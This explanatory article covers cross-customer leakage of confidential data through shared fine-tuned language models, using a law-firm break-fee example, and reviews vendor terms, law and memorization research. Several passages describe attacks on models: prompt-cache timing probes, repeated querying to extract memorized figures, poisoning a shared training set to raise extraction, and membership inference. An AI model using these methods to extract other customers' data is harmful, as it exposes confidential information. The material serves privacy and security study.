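# Leakage of confidential information between customers through shared model weights

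## How one customer's data can reach another through a shared model

Companies that sell software built on language models often train those models on their customers' documents to improve them. When several customers use the same trained model, one may learn another's confidential information from the model's outputs, which is called cross-customer leakage. A customer here is an organisation that both gives the vendor data and uses the vendor's model.

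Suppose a vendor sells a contract-drafting assistant to forty law firms and trains one model on all their contracts. Firm A's files include an unpublished merger agreement with an unusual break fee (the sum a party pays for walking away from a deal) of 3.65 per cent of the price, falling to 1.9 per cent after day 45. Some months later, a lawyer at firm B asks for a break-fee clause, and the assistant drafts one with the same two percentages and the same 45-day cutoff. Nobody at firm B has opened firm A's files, and the vendor's file permissions have worked as intended.

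### From a file to an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how likely each possible next token is, given the tokens so far. The software running the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats this until the clause is finished.

*Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) defines fine-tuning as continuing the training of an existing model, called the base model, on a smaller dataset chosen for a task. To fine-tune on firm A's agreement, the vendor splits it into examples, each with an input (a summary of the deal, say) and a target (the clause the lawyers wrote). For each token of the target, the training program takes the probability p that the model gave it and computes a loss, −ln p, which is large when p is small. The program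 then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss.

In a hypothetical example, the base model gives "3.65", treated as a single token, a probability of 1 in 2,000 after the words "a break fee of", for a loss of 7.6. After several training passes over firm A's agreement, the probability rises to 1 in 5 and the loss falls to 1.6. If the vendor then deleted the agreement, the weights would not change. If the lawyer at firm B writes a request that resembles firm A's deal and asks for five drafts, the chance of seeing 3.65 at least once is about two in three, compared with about 1 in 400 for the base model.

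That gap between the two models is called memorization. It means the weights hold information about particular training records that general patterns would not predict. *TRAP* (2026), a study of privacy in fine-tuned models, says that most measures of memorization test whether the trained model gives a sensitive token a higher probability than some reference would. A draft with a common fee of 3 per cent would therefore be poor evidence of memorization, because the reference would probably predict that figure too.

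The input half of a training example is also at risk of leaking, even when the vendor trains the model to produce only the target. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, studied the exposure of personal data that appears in inputs but never in targets. For the law firms, the deal summary would be at risk as well as the clause.

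A vendor can fine-tune a model without changing its original weights. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the vendor keeps those weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes replacing each weight matrix W with W′ = W + γBA, where γ is a constant and A and B are two thin matrices. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16 (the rank sets how thin A and B are), A and B together hold 131,072, less than one per cent as many. Even so, the paper concludes that adapters have enough capacity for the essential information in datasets of the size typically used for this kind of training. A single confidential figure, such as a break fee, takes up very little of that capacity.

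### Four ways to arrange the training

Whether firm A's fee can reach firm B through the weights depends on whose records shaped the weights that firm B queries.

| Arrangement | Customer records behind the weights firm B queries | Can firm A's fee cross through them? |
|---|---|---|
| No training on customer data | None | No |
| One adapter per customer | Firm B's own | No, if the server loads the right adapter |
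| Pooled fine-tuning | All forty firms' | Yes |
| Federated training | All forty firms', by way of model updates | Yes |

The first arrangement is common among large cloud providers. In the data terms for its Foundry service, Microsoft promises not to train foundation models on customers' prompts, outputs or training data without permission, and describes the models as stateless, meaning they retain no prompts. Firm B might still receive firm A's clause from such a model without any leak by the vendor, if a party to the merger had published the agreement, for example in a stock-exchange filing, and the base model had learned the clause from it.

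Separate adapters let a vendor specialise a model for each firm without mixing their records. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes companies running thousands of specialised models this way on one shared base. Microsoft uses LoRA adapters in its fine-tuning service, and under its terms, only the customer whose data produced a fine-tuned model may use it. With separate adapters, the forty firms would share a base model and perhaps a server, but no weights trained on another firm's records. The remaining danger is that the server mistakenly applies firm A's adapter to firm B's request. A vendor's assurance that it "uses adapters" is not enough, because a single adapter trained on all forty firms' contracts leaks in the same way as a fully retrained model.

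In pooled fine-tuning, which is that mixed case, a vendor further trains one model on the combined data of several customers, all of whom then use it. According to Microsoft's *Architectural approaches for AI and machine learning in multitenant solutions*, a guide for companies that serve many customers from one system, the cost of training a shared model typically grows more slowly with the number of customers than the cost of separate models. The guide recommends separate models where data is sensitive. For shared models, it recommends that vendors remove identifying information before training and make sure that customers understand and agree. Removing identifying information would do little for firm A, because it would strip out the names of the merging companies but leave the 3.65 per cent.

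Under federated training, the firms keep their contracts on their own machines and send the vendor only model updates, which a server combines. Information from one firm's contracts can still reach another firm, because every firm's updates shape the combined model and every firm queries it.

### Routes that bypass the weights

The lawyer at firm B could have received the same draft even if the model had never been trained on customer data. Vendors' systems also hold customer data in several places besides the model's weights, and a fault in any of them can look much the same to someone outside the vendor.

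Prompt caches are the best documented route. To save computation, a provider keeps the intermediate results for the start of a recent prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins the same way. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that a cache shared by all customers looks up entries by their tokens alone, regardless of who sent them. A user can therefore submit a guessed opening and time the reply. An unusually fast reply suggests that someone else recently sent the same words. The attacker that *CachePrune* (2026) considers needs only an ordinary user's privileges.

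Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 by sending prompts from one account and then timing responses to prompts with the same beginning from another. They found caches shared across all users at seven of the providers. At least five providers made changes after the researchers told them. Google Cloud confines caches for the Claude models it hosts to a single customer project. A cache can leak only recent prompts. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, an entry lasts five minutes from its last use by default, or an hour for customers who pay for it.

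Retrieval can leak much more. Many assistants search a store of documents and paste the best matches into the prompt. If the search doesn't check who may read each document, firm A's agreement can appear word for word in firm B's prompt. An engineering blog post, tianpan.co's *Cross-Tenant Data Leakage in Shared LLM Infrastructure*, describes how a developer can cause this by leaving out a single parameter, the one that restricts a search to one customer, so that the query runs over every customer's documents. The post describes a similar fault in the stores where AI agents keep notes between sessions, when code omits the prefix that marks whose notes they are.

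A vendor might also include a well-drafted past clause in the standing instructions sent with every request, as an example of good style. If the clause came from firm A, all forty firms' requests now contain the fee. Logs of prompts and answers also need to be kept separate. Microsoft logically separates the logs it stores for abuse review by customer resource. If a vendor trains on its logs, their contents can enter the shared weights. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) lists retained chatbot conversations as one of two usual ways of collecting fine-tuning data from users.

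An investigator can often tell these routes apart by reading the model's full input, including anything the system added to the lawyer's request. If the 3.65 per cent figure appears there, it could have come from the input rather than the weights. Otherwise, the weights are the likely source, unless the model produced the figure by chance.

### Why a record in the weights is hard to withdraw

When firm A complains about a misfiled document, the vendor can delete the file, revoke firm B's access, and check the records of who opened it. It cannot do the same with model weights. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) states that there is no way to cleanly identify and delete a specific piece of information in a model's parameters. The adjustments that raised the probability of 3.65 are spread across weights that also hold what the model learned from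 the other thirty-nine firms. The vendor can shut firm B out of the model entirely, but for the same reason it cannot let firm B use the model while withholding only the fee.

An output filter could block that one figure now that everyone knows about it. It would not block terms that nobody has noticed yet because, as Bhatt and colleagues point out, scanning tools cannot determine whether an answer comes from training data the user has no right to see.

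The dependable remedy is to train a new model without the record. Bogen and colleagues say this is expensive, often prohibitively so, and warn that even a retrained model may produce text resembling what the developer removed. Their cost estimate is for very large models trained from scratch. A vendor that kept its base model untouched has to repeat only the fine-tuning, a far smaller job, but it may have to do so each time a customer objects or leaves.

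Current practice seems to stop short of that. Kota, a product manager at Microsoft, writes in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining* that when an individual asks for erasure, privacy teams delete the source data and exclude the person from future training, but do not retrain models that have already learned from it. Kota defends this practice on the ground that one person's influence is diluted across billions of parameters, provided that the training was lawful and evaluation shows no memorization or leakage. The argument applies poorly to firm A, because the firm supplied roughly a fortieth of the fine-tuning data, far more than one person would, and the model has already leaked its break fee. Kota also acknowledges that the position is untested in enforcement.

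With separate adapters, a customer's data can be deleted in nearly the ordinary way. In *Separable Expert Architecture*, Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach (2026) built a system that keeps everything it learns about a user in a package of 2 to 5 megabytes, which includes a personal adapter, and never trains the shared weights on user data. After they removed the package, outputs matched those of the unpersonalised model in 82 to 89 per cent of checks. They attributed the mismatches to random variation between generated texts. They tested four synthetic users rather than companies, but the design provides more assurance than the checks because the shared weights contain nothing from the user that would need removing.

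### Who might learn the fee, and what they can see

The lawyer at firm B came across the confidential figure by accident. Bhatt and colleagues, writing about employees of a single company, stress that restricted training data can surface this way during routine work such as drafting an email. An accidental recipient sees one answer and may never realise that it is confidential, because the draft doesn't show where the figure came from.

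A customer who deliberately looks for another customer's data is more likely to find it. For example, someone at firm B who suspects that firm A handled a certain merger can ask the model for break-fee clauses in that industry hundreds of times, vary the wording, and note which unusual figures keep appearing.

A customer may also contribute data in order to cause leaks. Furukawa and Oprea tested an attacker who adds a few examples to a shared training set, knows only the set's general subject, and afterwards sees only the model's text. On one model fine-tuned on mathematics questions, the attacker recovered 2.38 per cent of other people's questions almost word for word when nobody had tampered with the data, and 8.84 per cent after planting fifty examples. Reaching those rates took up to about 40,000 sampled answers, and the rates may differ for contracts. Still, the attacker needed only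 the access that each of the forty firms has, which is to supply training data and query the resulting model.

How much any of these people can learn also depends on what the vendor exposes. If the service returns only text, firm B has to wait for the fee to appear. Some services also return token probabilities, and if they do so for text that the customer supplies, firm B can test a guess directly. It can submit the clause once with 3.65 and once with 3.5, then check whether the gap between their probabilities is wider than in a base model. An earlier attack that Furukawa and Oprea discuss relied on this kind of comparison, and they note that commercial services often withhold these probabilities.

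A customer has the most access to a model when it holds the weights. This happens when the vendor installs the model on the customer's own servers, and usually under federated training too, because each participant needs a copy to train. Anyone with the weights can compute the probability the model assigns to any clause and run unlimited queries, bypassing the vendor's filters and logs. Microsoft advises vendors to treat a model as about as sensitive as the raw data it was trained on. A vendor following that advice would treat installing a pooled model at firm B much like sending firm B the other thirty-nine firms' contracts.

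## Where vendors pool customer data, and what confidentiality duties they owe

Vendors' published policies differ on whether they train shared models on business customers' data. OpenAI (2026) lists its privacy commitments to businesses on a public page, while Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are part of the contract itself. Atlassian and Slack, which make workplace software, learn from customers' data to improve features that every customer uses, under the conditions in Atlassian's *Data practices built for responsible AI* and Slack's *Privacy Principles*. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) sets the rules for its coding assistant, Copilot. Bhatt and colleagues describe Copilot Tuning, a separate Microsoft product that lets an organisation fine-tune a model on its own data.

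| Vendor | Does business customers' data train shared models? | Key words |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No, unless the customer chooses to share it | "We do not train our models on your data by default" |
| Anthropic | No | "may not train models on Customer Content from Services" |
| Atlassian | Yes, with defaults that depend on the plan | "improve apps and experiences for all customers" |
| Slack | Yes, for models that do not generate text | "We do not develop LLMs or other generative models using customer data" |
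| GitHub (Copilot) | No on Business and Enterprise plans; yes on individual plans | "unless you opt out" |
| Microsoft Copilot Tuning, according to Bhatt and colleagues | No, each organisation tunes its own | "their own enterprise-specific data" |

### What the terms leave open

OpenAI's "by default" wording allows training if a customer agrees to it. Anthropic's ban on training has no such qualifier, but Anthropic may use any feedback a customer volunteers "without obligation to Customer". A lawyer who pastes a faulty draft into a feedback form might give Anthropic text that the ban would otherwise have covered.

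A model provider's promise also covers only the provider's own training. OpenAI tells businesses that custom models "are yours alone to use". Suppose the contract-drafting vendor fine-tunes a custom model through OpenAI on all forty firms' contracts. OpenAI keeps its promise by giving the model only to the vendor, but the forty firms still share it. A firm that wants to know whether anyone pools its contracts has to ask its vendor, even if the vendor can truthfully cite the model provider's ban on training.

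Atlassian planned to start using two kinds of customer data on 17 August 2026 to improve its products for all customers. In-app data is what users write, such as pages in its Confluence document tool and comments on tasks in its Jira project tracker. Metadata includes statistics about that content and common phrases that Atlassian extracts from searches and from chats with its assistant. Collection of in-app data is on by default for Free and Standard plans and off by default for Premium and Enterprise plans, and any customer can change the setting. Metadata collection is on for everyone, and only Enterprise customers can turn it off. The change affects roughly 300,000 organisations, according to *Atlassian Ties AI Data Collection Controls to Subscription Tier* (Carey, 2026).

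Before using either sort of data, Atlassian removes names, email addresses and other direct identifiers, and aggregates what remains. When it extracts phrases, it also drops any that are rare across customers. This filter would protect firm A more than the first safeguard would, because hardly any other customer's documents would contain its break fee alongside the same cutoff date, so the filter would probably discard the fee. But Atlassian describes the filter only for extracted phrases, keywords and topics, not for in-app data in general. According to The Stack's *Atlassian to train AI on data from all but its top-paying users*, the company has promised to retrain its models if a customer opts out. That goes well beyond the practice Kota described, which leaves existing models unchanged.

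Slack's shared models rank search results and recommend channels and emoji. Slack trains them on numbers derived from customers' activity, such as how often people have clicked a message. A model that returns an ordered list of channels cannot reproduce a customer's text. However, Slack's contract terms allow more than this. Its supplemental terms authorise its parent company, Salesforce, "to train models for use by the services and features" that the customer has access to, without limiting this to models that cannot generate text. That limit appears in Slack's published principles, and a company can usually change published principles more easily than a signed agreement. Customers have to email Slack to opt out of the shared models.

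From 24 April 2026, GitHub may train on prompts, outputs, code snippets and their context from people on Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans, unless they opt out. The change does not affect Copilot Business or Enterprise. A small company whose programmers each pay for a Pro plan could therefore contribute its code to a shared model without its managers having decided to.

### Incidents, and whether the weights were the route

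The best-known case of a chatbot repeating people's private messages comes from South Korea. In December 2020 the start-up Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, and withdrew it the following month. The company had built it from messages people had uploaded to its earlier apps for analysing their conversations with romantic partners. Some of Luda's replies contained what looked like real names and addresses. In April 2021 the country's Personal Information Protection Commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, about $93,000.

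The commission's findings do not show that the leaked messages came from the model's weights. Scatter Lab had trained its model on about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people, without removing names, phone numbers or addresses. It had also put about 100 million messages by women in their twenties into a database from which Luda chose its replies. A chatbot built that way can repeat a stranger's message word for word even if its weights have stored none of it. The exposed messages also came from members of the public who had used an app, not from business customers.

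The May 2024 dispute over Slack was about permission to use customers' data, and the complaint did not depend on any message having passed from one company's workspace to another's. *Slack Updates AI Principles After Customer Data Training Uproar* (Devlin, 2024) traced the dispute to a post by Corey Quinn, an executive at DuckBill Group, who pointed out that Slack trained models on customers' data unless they asked it not to. A viral post suggested that this included Slack's generative add-on, but *Slack's Data Privacy* (Stanford University IT, 2024) said that was wrong. Slack rewrote its principles within days. In a later copy of its reply, Slack (2025) conceded that the old wording could mislead and stated that its shared models never directly access the content of messages or files.

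Two early ChatGPT incidents that sometimes come up in discussions of leakage through model weights probably had other causes. In January 2023, Business Insider reported that an Amazon lawyer had warned colleagues not to give ChatGPT confidential information, and had mentioned seeing answers that closely matched existing Amazon material. Employees' recent prompts are an unlikely source, because ChatGPT had been public for less than two months and its training data mostly ended in 2021. Published documents or coincidence would better explain the resemblance. In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after some users saw the titles of other people's conversations. It traced the fault to a software library that handled cached data, so the weights were not the cause.

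No public case has confirmed that one business customer learned another's confidential information through the weights of a shared model. This is only modest reassurance, because many large vendors do not train text-generating models on pooled business data, so such leaks have had fewer chances to occur than the number of AI products suggests. Where vendors do pool data, the customer whose information leaks never sees the answer that contains it. Proving a leak would also require comparing the model with one trained without that customer's data, and usually only the vendor can do this.

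### What a vendor owes under its contract

A vendor's most direct duties are the ones it agreed to. Under Anthropic's fairly strict terms, a customer's inputs and outputs are confidential information, which Anthropic may use only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the agreement. It must destroy them promptly on request, except for backups and copies the law requires it to keep. If the contract-drafting vendor had signed similar terms, it would have broken them when it trained the shared model on firm A's agreement, months before the lawyer at firm B asked for a clause.

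Firm A might not recover much money even if it proved a breach. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and limit each side's liability to the fees paid over the previous twelve months. The only exception to these limits is for the parties' promises to defend each other against outsiders' claims. If firm A's contract had the same terms, it could prove that it lost a major client because of the leak and still recover no more than a year's fees. It could also ask a court to order the vendor to stop using the model, which might be more valuable than damages.

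In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against a vendor that breaks its promises, because it enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In January 2024, its technology staff warned companies that sell access to models that they could be liable for breaking a promise not to train on customers' data, wherever they had made that promise. The staff noted that the FTC had previously made companies delete models built on unlawfully obtained data, a remedy that would cover model weights. In February 2024, FTC staff warned that a company might also break the law by quietly changing its terms to permit new uses of data, especially data it had already collected.

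Atlassian gave customers about 90 days to adjust their settings before its change, and GitHub gave users about a month, so neither change was quiet in that sense. Both FTC statements are staff guidance, and they offer little help to a customer whose vendor openly asked for permission to pool customer data and received it.

### Why removing names does not settle the matter

Vendors that ask for this permission often promise to remove identifying details first. *Customer data for AI use* (Brown, 2026) examines that promise through the example of a manufacturer that gives an AI vendor twenty years of equipment-failure records, quality reports, operating manuals and troubleshooting guides. The vendor deletes employee names, customer identifiers and serial numbers, then uses the rest to improve its system. A competitor would gain far more from learning that a particular combination of vibration,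 temperature and maintenance history tends to come three weeks before a failure than from learning exactly when one machine failed.

Deleting the names does not remove that pattern, and pooling many records may make it easier to find. If the vendor's shared model helps other manufacturers spot the same warning signs, they benefit from the first manufacturer's experience without seeing any of its documents. Brown calls this a "knowledge leak". He adds that ownership and deletion clauses do not resolve this either, because they govern the files and not what the model has learned. The same difficulty arises when a model reveals business facts without quoting any record.

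Trade secret law can protect such a pattern even if no one's name appears in it. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, information qualifies if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out. The failure pattern could meet that definition, as could firm A's break fee while the merger stays private. A vendor with a duty to limit the secret's use is liable if it uses or discloses the secret without consent. The lawyer at firm B probably is not liable, because they had no reason to know where the figure came from.

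The vendor could still raise two defenses against the manufacturer in court. It could argue that its model found the same pattern in other manufacturers' records, since the law permits independent discovery. It could also compare its model to an engineer who changes jobs, since courts generally let employees take their general skill and experience with them, but not specific secrets. That comparison is weakest for a detail like firm A's break fee, which could only have come from one customer's records.

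A customer can also damage its own claim. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court explained that anyone who discloses a trade secret to people with no obligation to protect it loses the property right. A manufacturer that signed terms allowing its vendor to train a shared model on its manuals would have consented to at least some of the use it later complained of. It might also struggle to show that it took reasonable measures to keep the contents secret.

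### Lawyers' duties and the European test for anonymity

Law firms must meet their own duties before they contribute data. In Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), the American Bar Association's ethics committee advised lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering information about the client's case into a self-learning AI tool, which may reuse what lawyers type into it. The committee warned that standard wording in an engagement letter would not be enough. Firm A would have to explain to its client how the vendor's model might pass on the terms of the merger, and to whom. The committee saw a danger even when only one firm uses the tool, because information from one client's matter could surface in work for another. The opinion is advisory, and each state sets the binding rules.

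In Europe, data protection law adds duties wherever the records concern identifiable people. Those duties can extend to a model's weights, according to Opinion 28/2024 (December 2024) from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, and so falls outside that law, only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and an insignificant likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and they judge each model on the evidence, including how well it resists extraction and membership inference.

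For a pooled model trained on contracts, the vendor would have to show this for every executive and signatory named in forty firms' files. Even then, the model might leak the break fee, which is not information about a person. The board's test is still a useful template for a confidentiality clause, because it covers both accidental disclosure and deliberate attacks, and considers what other people could do with the model.

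In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB*, a case about comments sent to a consulting firm. It held that data stripped of direct identifiers may be personal data for one holder and not for another, depending on whether each holder can reasonably identify the people concerned. By the same reasoning, what other customers know would matter when a model is trained on pooled data, since a rival law firm might recognise a company and its executives from the terms of a deal.

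Two copyright judgments in November 2025 addressed whether a model's weights contain the works it was trained on. In a case brought by the German music rights society GEMA, a Munich court held that OpenAI's model contained copies of song lyrics it had memorised and could reproduce. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the weights of an image generator were not an infringing copy, because they did not store the images. Neither case involved confidential information. If courts applied the Munich reasoning to contracts, a clause requiring a vendor to destroy confidential information might extend to the weights, and firm A could demand that the vendor retrain the model.

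### Companies that restricted outside models in 2026

Some large companies limited their use of outside models rather than depend on such remedies. The dispute began with a storage rule described in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Since 9 June 2026, the company has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days as part of its safety work, on every platform that offers those models. Forrester noted in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* that the rule overrode earlier agreements to retain nothing, and that Anthropic does not train on the retained data.

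On 10 June, Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Claude Fable 5, one of the models covered, over concerns about customer data and confidential information while its lawyers assessed the rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes tests of AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions.

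By September, customers were worried about training as well as storage. The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model Use* reported that large firms were demanding new guarantees, or reducing or ending their use of outside models, because they feared that Anthropic or OpenAI could learn from their intellectual property. Both providers answered that they do not train on enterprise customers' data by default, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*. Anthropic added that it aggregates and anonymises the usage data it collects. In a separate analysis, The Information judged that the real threat was subtler and came from that usage data and from the chats that customers voluntarily share.

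The reported reasons for these restrictions concern what providers keep and what they might do with it, so the restrictions are not evidence that any model had leaked. They suggest that some large customers want more than a promise not to train on their data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* distinguishes that promise from a stronger one, not to hold the data at all. A provider that holds prompts could later change its policy, suffer a breach or receive a court order. In The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, but OpenAI says the order did not affect customers with zero-retention agreements.

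Both providers have since moved towards the stronger promise. Anthropic announced a programme that will store the 30 days of records on servers the customer chooses, and in the meantime it lets eligible businesses use Fable 5 without retention. OpenAI offers approved business customers its most capable models without logging their prompts or replies. A provider cannot train on prompts it never kept, so these arrangements also protect against leakage through the weights. They would not have helped firm A, whose vendor collected the contracts to train on them.

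## How fine-tuning stores individual records in the weights

Fine-tuning on firm A's contracts stored the break fee in the vendor's model weights, though nobody instructed the program to do so. This happened because fine-tuning lowers the loss on every token of every target, and for some tokens, such as those in the fee, the loss can fall only so far unless the weights hold the token itself.

### How a training step raises the probability of a figure

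Before picking a token, a language model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by dividing e^z for each token by the sum of e^z over all tokens. Because the loss is −ln p for the correct token, each training step pushes that token's score up in proportion to 1 − p and every other token's score down in proportion to its own probability. In the earlier example, the base model gave "3.65" a probability of 1 in 2,000, so the upward push is 0.9995, almost the maximum. A correct token that already has a probability of 98 per cent gets a push of 0.02. The largest changes come from the tokens the model predicted worst, and in a contract these include the figures that make the deal unusual.

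The program can change a score only by changing the weights that computed it from the preceding text. This makes "3.65" more likely after firm A's wording and also after other wording that the model represents in a similar way. A lawyer at firm B can therefore get the model to produce the figure with a request whose wording merely resembles firm A's.

Learning general patterns removes only part of the loss on a record. Suppose a contract contains an eight-digit account number, with one token per digit. From other contracts the model can learn that eight digits follow the words "account number", but each digit is still equally likely to be any of ten, so the loss stays at ln 10, or 2.3, per digit and 18.4 for the whole number. No other record contains information about those digits, so the loss can fall further only if the weights store them. The weights need to store less about a price such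 as a break fee, because break fees cluster around a few common values that the model can learn from other contracts.

The program trains on thirty-nine other firms' contracts between passes over firm A's agreement, and many of them have a different figure after the same words. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied this conflict in Pythia, a family of open models with published training data. They estimated how closely the updates from a passage's own appearances pointed in the direction that lowers its loss, where 1 is exactly that direction and 0 is no effect. Passages that the model had memorised after more than five appearances scored 0.3 to 0.4, against about 0.18 for passages it had not memorised. Updates from other data kept raising the loss on these frequent passages, and further appearances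 lowered it again.

Passages memorised after five or fewer appearances scored only about 0.25, but updates from other data hardly disturbed them. An unusual clause from firm A might survive for the same reason, even if it appeared only once. However, the study covered a model's initial training, and fine-tuning may behave differently.

### Memorization without overfitting

A model can memorise individual records without overfitting. Overfitting means that a model's average performance gets worse on new examples while it still improves on the training examples. Many developers guard against this by holding back some examples and keeping the version of the model with the lowest loss on them. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, did this after fine-tuning all the weights of GPT-2, a small model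 from 2019, on news articles. They then tried membership inference, which means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. They recognised 82.6 per cent of the training texts while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others.

One method uses only the tokens where the fine-tuned model's first guess is wrong. If the text was in the training data, the correct token has usually become more probable than it was in the base model, even though the fine-tuned model still ranks another token higher. A vendor that monitors only the loss on held-back examples would not detect this.

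Memorization can also begin very early. Eichin and colleagues found that, in the Pythia model with a billion parameters, the loss on passages the model would later memorize diverged from the loss on comparable passages within the first 1 per cent of training. Much of the memorization happened before the model's score on a test of basic grammar first levelled off. Stopping training early limits memorization, but a vendor cannot count on the model learning general patterns before confidential details.

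A model can also produce a training record without having memorised it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a training question that asks for 2 to the power of 100. A model that has learned to multiply can answer correctly without having seen the question. They also trained models on increasingly large collections of text with no duplicates. As the collections grew, the share of training passages that the models could complete fell until it nearly matched the share for unseen passages. At that point, the remaining successes came from good prediction.

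### Counting what the weights hold

To separate the two, Morris and colleagues measure memorization in bits, and Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, apply the same measure to adapters. It rests on a link between prediction and compression: software that uses a model's predictions to compress a text x needs about −log₂ p(x) bits, where p(x) is the probability the model gives to the whole text. This number is the code length. It is the familiar loss in different units, and each bit corresponds to halving the possibilities. The memorized bits are the reference code length minus the code length under the trained model, or zero if that is negative:

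m(x) = max(0, −log₂ Q(x) + log₂ p(x))

Here Q(x) is the probability of the text under a reference that contains no information about that particular record.

The measured amount of memorisation depends heavily on the reference model. After training, the model gives "3.65" a probability of 1 in 5, a code length of 2.3 bits. The base model gives it 1 in 2,000, or about 11 bits, so by this comparison the weights seem to have memorised between 8 and 9 bits. Some of that gain comes from learning what break fees generally look like, because the base model had not seen the other firms' contracts either. Suppose a model trained on the other thirty-nine firms alone gives the figure a probability of 1 in 200, or 7.6 bits. The information specific to firm A is then 5.3 bits.

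Tan and colleagues avoided this difficulty by training adapters on random sequences. Each sequence consisted of 64 tokens drawn independently from a list of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence exactly 704. Because there was no pattern to learn, any bits an adapter saved in encoding a sequence had to be information about that sequence. On 1,024 random sequences outside the training data, the adapters saved less than a quarter of a bit per sequence.

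### How much an adapter can hold

The main measurements used a model with 2.2 million weights, small enough to train for 256,000 steps. The researchers placed adapters on its attention layers, its MLP layers, or both. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, while MLP layers process each position separately.

| Weights that training could change | Number of parameters | Bits stored per parameter |
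|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| Adapter on both, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| Adapter on MLP layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| Adapter on both, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| Adapter on both, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| Adapter on attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |

Raising the adapter's rank from 1 to 16 multiplied its parameters by 16 and its total storage by about 23, because each parameter also stored more. Of the three adapters with about 37,000 parameters, the one on MLP layers stored 50% more than the one on attention layers. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, an ordinary pretrained model, the MLP adapter stored more than four times as much as the attention adapter. Developers often choose MLP layers for better accuracy, which also gives the adapter more room for customers' records.

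These rates vary between models. Morris and colleagues found about 3.6 bits per parameter in models trained from scratch, close to the figure for the whole model here. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits for another family of small models, trained on random labels.

Adapting every linear layer of a model with seven or eight billion parameters at rank 16 gives an adapter with roughly 42 million parameters. Such an adapter could hold between 84 million bits, at 2.0 bits per parameter, and 143 million bits, at 3.4, or about 10 to 18 megabytes. The lower figure would be enough for the digits of about three million account numbers. This is an extrapolation, because the largest model that Tan and colleagues measured had 1.5 billion parameters, and storage was still rising slowly when they stopped training.

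This figure is also an upper limit on storage, not a prediction of how much will leak. In a separate experiment, the same researchers fine-tuned a 2.2-million-parameter adapter on 2,000 three-digit additions. The adapter stored about 193 bits specific to those examples, although it had room for over four million at 2 bits per parameter. Contracts contain far more unpredictable information than sums do, so they would probably fill more of the space. Even so, firm A's break fee and cutoff date would take up only a few dozen bits.

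A model's ability to quote a record does not rise steadily with the amount of information it has stored about it. In *How LoRA Remembers?*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that always outputs its most probable token is certain to output the correct one if that token's probability is above one half. Below that, another token may be more probable, and one wrong token can make everything after it wrong. Some of their adapters had an average loss near zero and still reproduced almost nothing correctly. They also found that the fall in loss grows as a power of the adapter's rank and shrinks as a power of the text's length, which makes short items such as prices, codes and dates the easiest to store.

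### Training on customers' ratings instead of their text

A vendor could train on customers' ratings of the model's answers instead of using their documents as targets. Reinforcement learning works this way, and a widely used form is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes several answers, and a program or a person scores them. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. If all the answers are equally bad, they all receive the average score, so the scores don't change the weights.

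Tan and colleagues compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce a target. Both methods used the same small adapter on a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B and made three passes over the same 2,000 prompts. Most prompts contained an invented personnel record and asked for one field from it. For some prompts, the researchers planted a secret, such as a user's code, that appeared only in the training target. Both methods taught the model to answer every held-back question correctly, but the results for the secrets were very different.

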